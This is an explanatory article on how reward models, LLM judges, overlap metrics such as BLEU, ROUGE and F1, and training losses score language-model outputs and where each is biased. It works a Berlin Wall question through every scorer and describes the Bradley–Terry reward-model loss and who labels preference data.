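# Reward models, LLM judges, overlap metrics and training losses: what each measures and where each is biased

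## The four kinds of score and one example for all of them

Developers of language models use automatic scores to train models and to compare the text they produce. They mostly use four kinds. A reward model is a language model trained further to give a response a single number. A large language model (LLM) judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to compare or grade responses in words. An overlap metric, such as BLEU, ROUGE or F1, counts the words that a response shares with an answer known to be good. A training loss is the quantity that the training procedure minimizes. The word "scorer" covers all four.

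The four kinds of score take different inputs and rest on different data, so they don't all measure the same thing. A response that ranks first under one can rank last under another. Researchers have also tended to study them separately. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do much the same job under different terminology, since both take generated text and return a score for how good it is. By Gehrmann's count, citations between the two fields made up fewer than 10% of the papers cited. Commercial tools separate the scores less sharply. OpenAI's developer guide *Graders* lists exact string checks, BLEU and ROUGE similarity, and prompted model graders side by side, for use in evaluation or as the reward in fine-tuning, though OpenAI is now withdrawing the feature.

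### Tokens, prompts and policies

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, describes a language model as assigning probabilities to text. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and these steps repeat until the text is complete.

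What the user supplies is the prompt, *x*. What the model produces after it is the response, *y*, which much of the literature calls a completion. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token in position *t* and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.8 given the first, the pair has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. No factor exceeds 1, so adding tokens can lower the product but never raise it.

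The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is usually the entire response, so the policy is the language model in training, seen as a distribution over the responses it might give.

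Two kinds of data come up repeatedly below. A reference is a text that someone has accepted as a good answer, and a scorer can compare a response to it. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the first. The label doesn't record why that response is better or by how much, and it would be the same if both responses had been poor.

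### From pretraining to evaluation

Training starts from random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and adjust the parameters to make the token that comes next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert compares two models on the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was further trained as an assistant, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

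Supervised fine-tuning keeps the objective of pretraining but applies it to a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses instead of learning from fixed targets, a scorer gives each response a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more probable. *Controllable AI* (2026) identifies this training on the model's own outputs as the difference from the earlier stages. Developers often add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Many also add a preference tuning stage before reinforcement learning, in which they train the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

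*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such pipeline in full, for a family of open models led by the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens and was followed by two shorter stages, one on 100 billion selected tokens and one on long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these three stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine more. For the reasoning model's preference pairs, the team took the preferred response from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a far smaller model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. They assigned these labels without comparing the responses, expecting that the large model would usually do better.

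In the reinforcement learning stage, the scorer depended on the task. The team used rules to check mathematical answers, test cases to check code, and an LLM judge to grade general conversation, with a reference answer where one existed. Before that stage, they had used an overlap metric, F1, to filter one set of chat prompts. They generated eight responses to each prompt, computed their F1 against a reference answer, and removed prompts whose average was below 0.1 or above 0.8.

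Ettinger and colleagues evaluated their models throughout development. Small trial models score at chance on many benchmarks, so at that scale they measured how improbable the correct answer was under each model, per byte of text, which is closely related to the training loss. For larger base models they used F1 on short-answer question sets such as SQuAD, among many other tests. After post-training they added AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that depends on an LLM judge. They also set aside four benchmarks that they did not run the models on before release.

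That list of rewards doesn't include a trained reward model, which was central to the older recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Lambert, OpenAI fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 examples, trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model on another 31,000 prompts.

### What goes in and what comes out

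A reward model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number with no fixed upper or lower limit. Developers usually train it on preference pairs using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of people preferring one response to the other depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores.

An LLM judge takes written instructions, a prompt, one or more responses, and sometimes a reference. It outputs text, and a program extracts from it a winner, a grade such as 7 out of 10, or a mark for each criterion in a rubric.

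An overlap metric compares a response with one or more references, normally without using the prompt. It applies a fixed formula to the words or word sequences they share and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1.

A training loss is a single number computed from the model's current parameters and a batch of training examples. An algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the parameters to lower this number. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the cross-entropy, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the actual tokens.

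Training loss fits least well among the four kinds of score, because it measures how well a model predicts a text rather than how good the text is. It can score responses only if we choose a fixed model and measure how improbable each response is under it. The same response gets a different score under a different model.

The other kinds of score are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. Developers train reward models by minimising a loss, and they can use an LLM judge to label the preference pairs. Terminology also varies, and Lambert covers LLM judges under generative reward modelling.

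### Three answers about the Berlin Wall

One example can illustrate all four scorers. The prompt is "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" and the reference is "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989".

| Answer | Text | Date | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It fell on 9 November 1989 | right | 6 |
| B | The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1961 | wrong | 8 |
| C | The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989, a date that many people around the world still remember as a turning point | right | 22 |

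East Germany began building the Wall in August 1961, so Answer B gives the year construction began, not the year the Wall fell. The reference answer also depends on what "fall" means. It uses the opening of the border on 9 November 1989, but demolition went on until 1994, and someone who took "fall" to mean the physical removal would want a different answer. Any score based on comparing responses with this reference depends on the same interpretation.

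Answer B should rank last on any sensible view, but the order of A and C is less clear. Both give the same date, and C adds an unrequested remark that provides a little context. Someone checking a date will prefer A, while a reader who likes some context might prefer C.

An overlap metric would put B last only if it gave extra weight to the year, the word that answers the question. B differs from the reference in one word out of eight. A lacks three of the reference's words because it has "It" in place of "The Berlin Wall", and a plain word count doesn't match a pronoun to the name it stands for. C contains the whole reference, so its rank depends on how much the formula penalizes fourteen extra words.

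A reward model normally sees no reference when it scores. It can reliably catch a false date only if its parameters already encode the correct one and the preference labels it was trained on penalized false dates. If annotators seldom looked dates up, their labels would have rewarded something else, perhaps fluency, and B is as fluent as the reference. The order of A and C would depend on how those annotators had treated padding.

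An LLM judge that is given the reference only has to compare two years. Without it, the judge must know the date from training, as the reward model must. When comparing A with C, the judgment depends largely on the instructions, which can conflict. The prompt for MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark, is reprinted by Lambert. It lists "level of detail" as a factor to consider, then adds: "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." The judge prompt in *Olmo 3* specifies an "appropriate level of detail". Under either wording, it is unclear whether the remark about a turning point counts as detail or padding.

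A loss-based score favours the right date only if the model behind it gives "1989" more probability than "1961" after "9 November". Text about the Wall mentions both years often, so the model must have learned which event goes with which year. The score measures how predictable C's extra clause is, not whether it is useful, and the result depends on whether one sums or averages over the tokens.

### Three things that "bias" can mean

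Suppose a scorer ranks Answer C above Answer A. Calling this a bias could mean that the ranking is wrong, that the scorer favors long answers in general, or that it favors them more than people do. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A ranking is a mistake only relative to a stated standard. Ranking C above A is an error if the standard is "the correct date and no more than the question asks", but not if it is only "the correct date". Ranking B above A is an error under both. A single error is also weak evidence of bias, since the scorer may simply not know the date. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures bias only on comparisons that the judge originally got right, so that ignorance does not count as bias.

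To show that a scorer systematically prefers a feature, you need many pairs of responses that differ in that feature and little else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. Their skew rate is the share of pairs in which the scorer favours the version with the feature. However, rewriting can change more than the intended feature. In their example for length, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise grows to include a recommended 30 minutes a day and a point about cortisol, a stress hormone. A scorer could reasonably give credit for this added information.

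The third meaning compares a scorer with people, who have skews too. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority. They call the share of pairs on which a scorer disagrees with that majority its miscalibration rate. List formatting shows why skew and miscalibration need to be measured separately. The models they tested favoured the list version 89.5% of the time, yet the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because most people liked the lists as well. With flattery, by contrast, LLM judges favoured the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of cases, while people favoured it in about half.

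A scorer and people can favour padded answers equally often and still disagree on most pairs. If each favours the padded answer in 60 of the same 100 pairs, the two sets of 60 may share only 20 pairs, in which case the scorer and the people disagree on 80. A high rate of agreement also doesn't show which way a scorer leans when it disagrees with people. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that accuracy against human preferences can hide the idiosyncrasies of individual judges. Of the four models it compares, three had a length bias and the fourth, Skywork, did not.

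A scorer can also agree with people and still be wrong. If most annotators pick Answer C because it sounds fuller, a scorer that picks C is not miscalibrated, but its choice fails the standard that an answer should say no more than the question asks.

Definitions in the literature often combine these meanings. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes verbosity bias as favouring longer responses even when they are less clear or less accurate than shorter ones, which is both a skew and an error. Self-preference also combines the two, because it means that a scorer favours text from itself or the model it was developed from more than the text's quality warrants. Applying either term requires an independent view of quality. With Answer C, somebody has to decide what the remark about a turning point is worth before calling a preference for it a bias.

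## Overlap metrics: BLEU, ROUGE and token F1

Overlap metrics need no training data or model, and anyone can work out a score by hand. Researchers built BLEU for machine translation, ROUGE for summarization and token F1 for question answering, and later applied them to the open-ended text that chat models write.

### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 for developers who changed their translation systems often and could not ask people to rate the output each time. The aim, which Reiter quotes in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, was to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas".

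The formula compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. "On 9 November" is a 3-gram. For each length from 1 to 4, BLEU computes a precision, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference, a rule called clipping. Without clipping, a response consisting of "the" eight times would have perfect single-word precision against the Berlin Wall reference. Write $c(g, y)$ for the number of times the n-gram *g* occurs in the response *y*, and $c(g, r)$ for the number of times it occurs in the reference *r*. The number of clipped matches is

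$$m_n = \sum_{g} \min\big(c(g, y),\, c(g, r)\big)$$

A text of $|y|$ words contains $|y| - n + 1$ n-grams, so the precision for length *n* is

$$p_n = \frac{m_n}{|y| - n + 1}$$

BLEU multiplies the four precisions and takes the fourth root, which gives their geometric mean. Precision alone would favour very short responses, since the single word "1989" has a single-word precision of 1. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which equals 1 when the response is at least as long as the reference and $e^{1 - |r|/|y|}$ when it is shorter:

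$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

When BLEU is computed with several references, an n-gram can match any of them. The clipping limit is the n-gram's highest count in any one reference, and the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the response.

Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets. The standard calculation adds up the matches over every sentence and divides by the total number of n-grams, instead of averaging sentence scores. If any of the four precisions is zero, the whole product is zero, which happens often with single sentences but almost never over thousands of them. For example, "9 November 1989" is a good answer to the Berlin Wall question, but it has only three words, so it contains no 4-gram to match. People who score each response separately usually add a small constant to avoid zeros, which is called smoothing.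 *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) used smoothing to score answers to Reddit questions one at a time.

The three Berlin Wall answers are long enough to score without smoothing. The calculation below uses lower-case words without punctuation and keeps articles.

| | A (right, short) | B (wrong year) | C (right, padded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-grams matched | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 22 |
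| 2-grams matched | 4 of 5 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 21 |
| 3-grams matched | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 20 |
| 4-grams matched | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 19 |
| Geometric mean | 0.760 | 0.841 | 0.313 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.717 | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.544 | 0.841 | 0.313 |

B has the highest BLEU score by a wide margin, even though its date is wrong. A and B each miss one n-gram at each length, the one containing "It" in A and the one containing "1961" in B. BLEU counts the harmless pronoun and the false date as the same mistake, and the pronoun lowers the score more because A has fewer n-grams. The brevity penalty lowers A further, although A would trail B even without it. C matches every n-gram in the reference, but its fourteen extra words enlarge the denominators of all four n-gram precisions. Clipping also lowers C's score slightly, because "the" occurs twice in C and only once in the reference.

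An error's position also affects how much it lowers BLEU. In B the year comes last, so it belongs to only one n-gram of each length. If the reference were "On 9 November 1989 the Berlin Wall fell" and the response again had 1961 in place of 1989, the wrong year would be in the middle and would spoil two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams. BLEU would be 0.5 instead of 0.841 for the same factual mistake.

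### ROUGE and token F1

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE, for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, in 2004, as a way to compare automatic summaries with summaries written by people. A summary can fail by leaving out something important, and precision doesn't register omissions. ROUGE-N therefore uses recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the response covers:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{m_n}{|r| - n + 1}$$

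ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. Adding words to a response can raise its recall but never lower it. This is tolerable when every summary has the same length limit, but chat responses usually have no limit. Many researchers, including Krishnappa and colleagues, now combine recall with precision and still call the result ROUGE.

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) points out that the words need not be adjacent. Dividing the list's length by the reference's length gives recall, and dividing it by the response's length gives precision. A response with the words of the Berlin Wall reference in reverse order would still have a ROUGE-1 of 1, but its ROUGE-L would be one eighth. In Answers A, B and C the shared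 words keep their order, so ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1.

Token F1 became a standard score for question answering through the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each with an answer that is a segment of the passage. Their F1 treats both texts as bags of words, ignoring order, and takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This simplifies to twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts:

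$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,m_1}{|y| + |r|}$$

When a question has several reference answers, an answer's token F1 is its highest score against any of them. The overall score is the average over all questions. Each answer therefore gets a meaningful score of its own, which BLEU wasn't designed to provide.

Rajpurkar and colleagues needed partial credit because people highlight slightly different segments. When they scored one person's answers against other people's, the answers matched exactly 77.0% of the time, while the average F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential phrases, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", which have an F1 of 67% after articles are removed.

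The human F1 score therefore partly reflects annotators' habits about where to start and end an answer. For a revised version of the dataset, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives a human F1 of 91.22, which models passed in September 2018. A model could pass that score by learning the annotators' habits or by reading the passages better.

For the Berlin Wall answers, single-word precision, recall and F1 are as follows.

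| | A (right, short) | B (wrong year) | C (right, padded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.833 | 0.875 | 0.364 |
| Recall (ROUGE-1) | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.0 |
| F1 | 0.714 | 0.875 | 0.533 |

C ranks first on recall because it contains the whole reference, and recall does not penalize its extra clause. It ranks last on precision because nearly two thirds of its words have no match. C also ranks last on F1, which combines the two, because its low precision outweighs its perfect recall. B is not last in any row. The official SQuAD calculation drops articles, which changes the F1 scores to 0.857 for B, 0.769 for A and 0.56 for C but does not change their order.

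### Why the wrong answer wins

All of these formulas give every word the same weight. B shares seven of its eight words with the reference, but three of those seven are "the Berlin Wall", which any response could copy from the question and which tells the reader nothing about the date they asked for. Overlap metrics normally don't take the prompt as input, so words that merely repeat it count in full.

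A shorter reference helps somewhat. If the reference were "9 November 1989", as it probably would be in SQuAD, F1 with articles removed would be 0.667 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.286 for C. A now scores higher than B, but C, which is also right, still scores below B. If the responses were shortened too, the wrong answer "9 November 1961" would have an F1 of 0.667, while "1989", which is correct but less specific, would have 0.5.

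*From Issues to Insights* (2026), a study of explanations generated from software projects' issue-tracking data, considered BLEU, ROUGE and a related metric, METEOR, but used an LLM judge instead. It reports that such metrics often penalized valid paraphrases and missed small factual errors, such as a file limit of "50MB" where the right figure was "500MB".

An overlap metric measures how much wording a response shares with a reference text that somebody chose, so the facts affect the score only through the choice of reference. If the reference had mistakenly given the year as 1961, B would have scored a perfect 1 on BLEU and F1 despite giving the wrong year.

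### Criticism of BLEU since 2006

The best-known early criticism of BLEU is *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006), which argued that a higher score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. At the time, translation researchers routinely reported a higher score as an improvement in quality.

Part of their case was that BLEU constrains word order only through matching n-grams, so one can cut a translation wherever two neighbouring words form no matching pair and shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. Their example, an 18-word translation with 10 matching pairs, splits into 8 pieces, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, most of them nonsense. One can also swap a word that matches nothing for any other such word, so "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November bananas" has the same BLEU score as Answer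 B.

Callison-Burch and colleagues describe a case from the 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation systems by the US standards agency NIST, in which the entry that human raters ranked first came sixth out of seven on BLEU. In one sentence, the reference translation said that Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, "would boycott" a conference. The top-ranked entry said he "will not attend", which matches neither word, and scored 5 and 4 out of 5 for conveying the meaning. A rival translation left out the boycott and scored 3 and 2, even though it matched more single words in the reference, 27 against 24.

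However, English speakers had produced the preferred entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result, while the other six entries were fully automatic systems of one type. Among those six, BLEU explained 87% of the variation in how well people thought the meaning came across. With the edited entry included, it explained 14%. Callison-Burch and colleagues also found that BLEU greatly underestimated the quality of Systran, a translator built on hand-written rules, compared with statistical systems. On this evidence, BLEU works reasonably well for comparing versions of one kind of system but can fail badly when comparing different kinds.

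Reiter (2018) gathered 284 published correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. Most correlations were 0.70 or higher when BLEU ranked whole translation systems, but they were poor for individual texts and for systems that generate text without translating. Even for whole translation systems, the correlation varied widely between years, from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013 in an annual competition on German–English news translation. Reiter concluded that developers could use BLEU to check their own progress on translation, but that researchers should not rely on it as the main evidence for a scientific claim.

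By that standard, the Berlin Wall example is an unfair test of BLEU because it applies BLEU to single texts outside translation, but it does reflect how people often use BLEU now. Researchers have also trained models to maximize overlap scores, which raises separate problems that a later section covers.

BLEU is still used in translation but is no longer the default metric. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes it as still effective at identifying poor translations and large improvements, but less reliable when translations are already good. The basic objection to BLEU has hardly changed since 2006. *FOLBench* (2026), a test suite that compares the logical content of texts, criticizes BLEU and ROUGE for matching strings, which makes them poor at detecting contradictions and equivalent phrasing.

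### How far better references help

Some researchers replied that BLEU's flaws come partly from the references. Human translators tend to follow the word order of the original, which produces a stiff style called "translationese". A system that translates in the same style will match more n-grams than one that writes naturally. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) asked linguists to reword existing German references as much as they could without changing the meaning. They then used BLEU to rank 22 English–German systems with each set of references and compared the rankings with human ratings. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.72 with the original references to 0.79 with the reworded ones.

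People rated the reworded references as slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100), so the improvement came from the change in wording. Using more references worked less well. When Freitag and colleagues gave BLEU two standard translations and a rewording of each, the correlation was only 0.75. A response can match any reference in the set, so the standard translations still supplied most of the matches.

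A second reference also helps unevenly in the Berlin Wall example, depending on how closely it matches A's wording. Adding "It came down on 9 November 1989" raises A's BLEU from 0.544 to 0.673, because "it" now has a match and the reference closest in length is shorter. B stays at 0.841 and still scores higher. If the second reference were instead "It fell on 9 November 1989", A would match it word for word and score 1.

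Even so, variety in the references generally helps. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) found that adding differently worded references brought traditional metrics significantly closer to human evaluation on several generation tasks. The best evidence for chat comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' responses. The site has no references, so other language models wrote them. With five references per prompt, BLEU gave the higher score to the response the user preferred 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer response matched the user's choice 65.1% of the time, and two strong reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6%.

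BLEU can be useful for open-ended text. For example, one prompt asked for the world population in 2000, and the reference gave about 6.1 billion. The response with that figure had a BLEU of 0.18, against 0.10 for one that gave 6.955 billion. Overlap can favour the true answer when the reference contains the fact and the wrong answer doesn't closely match the rest of the reference.

However, BLEU's agreement with users depended largely on which model wrote the reference. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time. With a reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, worse than picking by length. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning prompts. Chang and colleagues suggest this is probably because equivalent expressions can be written differently.

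Opinion questions pose a different problem, because a large set of references gives even an irrelevant response something to match. Krishnappa and colleagues used every direct human reply to a Reddit question as a reference, typically 14, and kept each response's best match. Five models scored between 21.1% and 22.6% on BLEU-1, the version that uses only single words, so the metric barely separated them. Responses that the researchers deliberately paired with the wrong question averaged 16.6%, low enough for BLEU-1 to distinguish them from relevant answers.

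### Exact match and checked answers

Benchmarks with short answers often report exact match, which is 1 if the response and a reference are identical after minor clean-up and 0 otherwise. A, B and C all score 0, so exact match does not distinguish a wrong date from a right one in different words. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) gives the example of "NE Patriots", which fails exact match when the reference has "New England Patriots". The problem disappears only when the right answer has a single written form, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

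*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* groups mathematical equivalence with BLEU and ROUGE-L as "reference-based metrics". All three need a reference, but BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how much wording an answer shares with it. A program that checks equivalence verifies the answer by converting both texts into mathematical values and testing whether the values are equal. Word overlap can give misleading scores for such answers. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but share no word, so their F1 is 0. "12 metres" and "13 metres" have an F1 of 0.5, although they cannot both be correct.

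One could check the Berlin Wall answers in the same way by extracting the date from each and comparing it with 9 November 1989. A and C would pass and B would fail, a result none of the formulas above produced. The check would not cover C's extra clause. It could also make mistakes. "11/9/1989" means 9 November to an American and 11 September to a British reader, and a program that looked only for the date would accept "The Wall did not fall on 9 November 1989".

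Many answers have no value that a program can extract so easily, and overlap can then serve as a preliminary step. The questions in ListQA have lists of three to ten items as answers, and only some of the lists must follow a set order. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use ROUGE-1 only to pair each item in the response with its most likely counterpart in the reference. An LLM judge then marks each pair correct or incorrect.

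## Reward models: a score learned from preferences

Overlap metrics need a reference for every prompt, but many requests, such as those for a poem or advice on a difficult letter, have no single suitable reference. Developers can score responses to these requests with a reward model, which learns from preference pairs instead.

### Replacing the output layer

Developers start from an existing language model, usually one that already follows instructions. For each token it reads, the model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which encodes that token together with the text before it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a common starting point, the list has 4,096 entries. The output layer normally converts it into about 128,000 scores, one for each token that could come next. Developers discard that layer and attach a far smaller one, the scalar head, which computes a weighted sum:

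$$r_\theta(x, y) = w \cdot h_\theta(x, y) + b$$

Here $h_\theta(x, y)$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response, after the model has processed the whole prompt and response. The head has weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and θ stands for all the model's parameters, including the head's. The head starts out random, so the score is meaningless at first. Training usually adjusts the head and the network beneath it together.

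*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of legal preferences, calls reward models with such a newly initialised head "discriminative". It calls reward models that write a judgment in words "generative"; these work much as LLM judges do.

A reward model with a scalar head takes little compute to run because it generates no text. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Nvidia from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and equates the compute for one score to that for generating a single token. A judge of the same size may generate hundreds of tokens per score. This difference adds up quickly in reinforcement learning, where the scorer has to grade every response the policy produces.

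The reward model can also be smaller than the policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers built the reward model for InstructGPT from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with its final layer removed. They used only a 6-billion-parameter version, even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved computation and because training a reward model as large as that policy could be unstable.

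### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A preference pair shows which of two responses should score higher, but it gives neither response a target score. Developers get around this with a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength *p*, and the probability that item *i* wins against item *j* is its share of their combined strength:

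$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. The output of a scalar head can be negative, which a strength cannot, so developers set $p = e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

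where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives Answer A about the Berlin Wall a score of 2.0 and the padded Answer C a score of 1.0. Since $e^{2} = 7.389$ and $e^{1} = 2.718$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 7.389 / 10.107, or 0.731. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference enters the formula.

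Training makes the labels in the data as probable as possible under the model. Write $y_c$ for the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the actual choice | Loss |
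|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.313. If the annotator chose C, it is 1.313, and training narrows the gap between the two scores and eventually reverses it. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence have little effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, identifies the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

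Annotators often disagree, and the best score gap between two responses depends on how they split. If 70% of them would choose A over C, the average loss is lowest when the model's probability is also 0.70, which requires a gap of 0.85. If 95% would choose A over the false Answer B, the best gap is 2.94. The gap therefore reflects how many people would choose a response, not how much better it is. A response with one trivial typo might lose to its corrected version 99 times in 100, and the best gap for that pair would be 4.6, wider than the gap between a true date and a false one.

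These gaps also constrain one another. If A scores 0.85 above C and 2.94 above B, C must score 2.10 above B, and the model must predict that 89% of annotators prefer C to B. If the real figure were 99%, no three scores could reproduce all three percentages. Preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, fit even worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that such circles typically come from near ties, subjective questions and groups of annotators with conflicting tastes. The paper uses the Bradley–Terry loss anyway, as a smooth approximation, and describes that loss as still the dominant choice for open reward models.

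Some developers collect more comparisons by asking annotators to rank several responses instead of choosing between two. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

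Some preference datasets also record how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. Lambert describes how Meta used this in Llama 2, subtracting a margin inside the loss from the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses. If the chosen response had a rating of 5 and the rejected one a 2, the margin would be 3, and a score gap of 1 would produce a loss of 2.127 instead of 0.313. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues instead multiply the loss by the strength of the preference, so that clearer preferences count for more.

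### Who labels the pairs

The early datasets came from human contractors. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the sizes of some that many researchers reused. OpenAI's summary dataset has 92,000 comparisons, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets each have more than 40,000 training examples. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI and selected them with a screening test. They agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons.

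People labelled all of Nvidia's recent HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions judged its 40,476 samples, which contain responses from 17 language models. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. Three to five people independently compared each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, and each wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the web but not use language models.

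Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgments that agreed most and discarded samples where even those three were far apart. The remaining judgments agree very well (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because of the filtering. A reward model trained on such data learns from few questions on which people seriously disagree.

From late 2023, several teams replaced human annotators with a language model. The datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar use GPT-4's preferences. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained 120 reward models on two data mixtures. The first, made for the Tülu 3 models, has about 270,000 pairs, all labelled by GPT-4o as an LLM judge. For the second, the company Skywork selected about 80,000 pairs from existing datasets, some with human labels and some with automatic ones.

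Developers also combine human and synthetic labels in one training set. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model was trained on more than 2.4 million pairs, some human and some synthetic. INF-ORM's developers took Skywork's pairs and had GPT-4o label how much better each chosen response was than the rejected one.

### How Skywork built its second series

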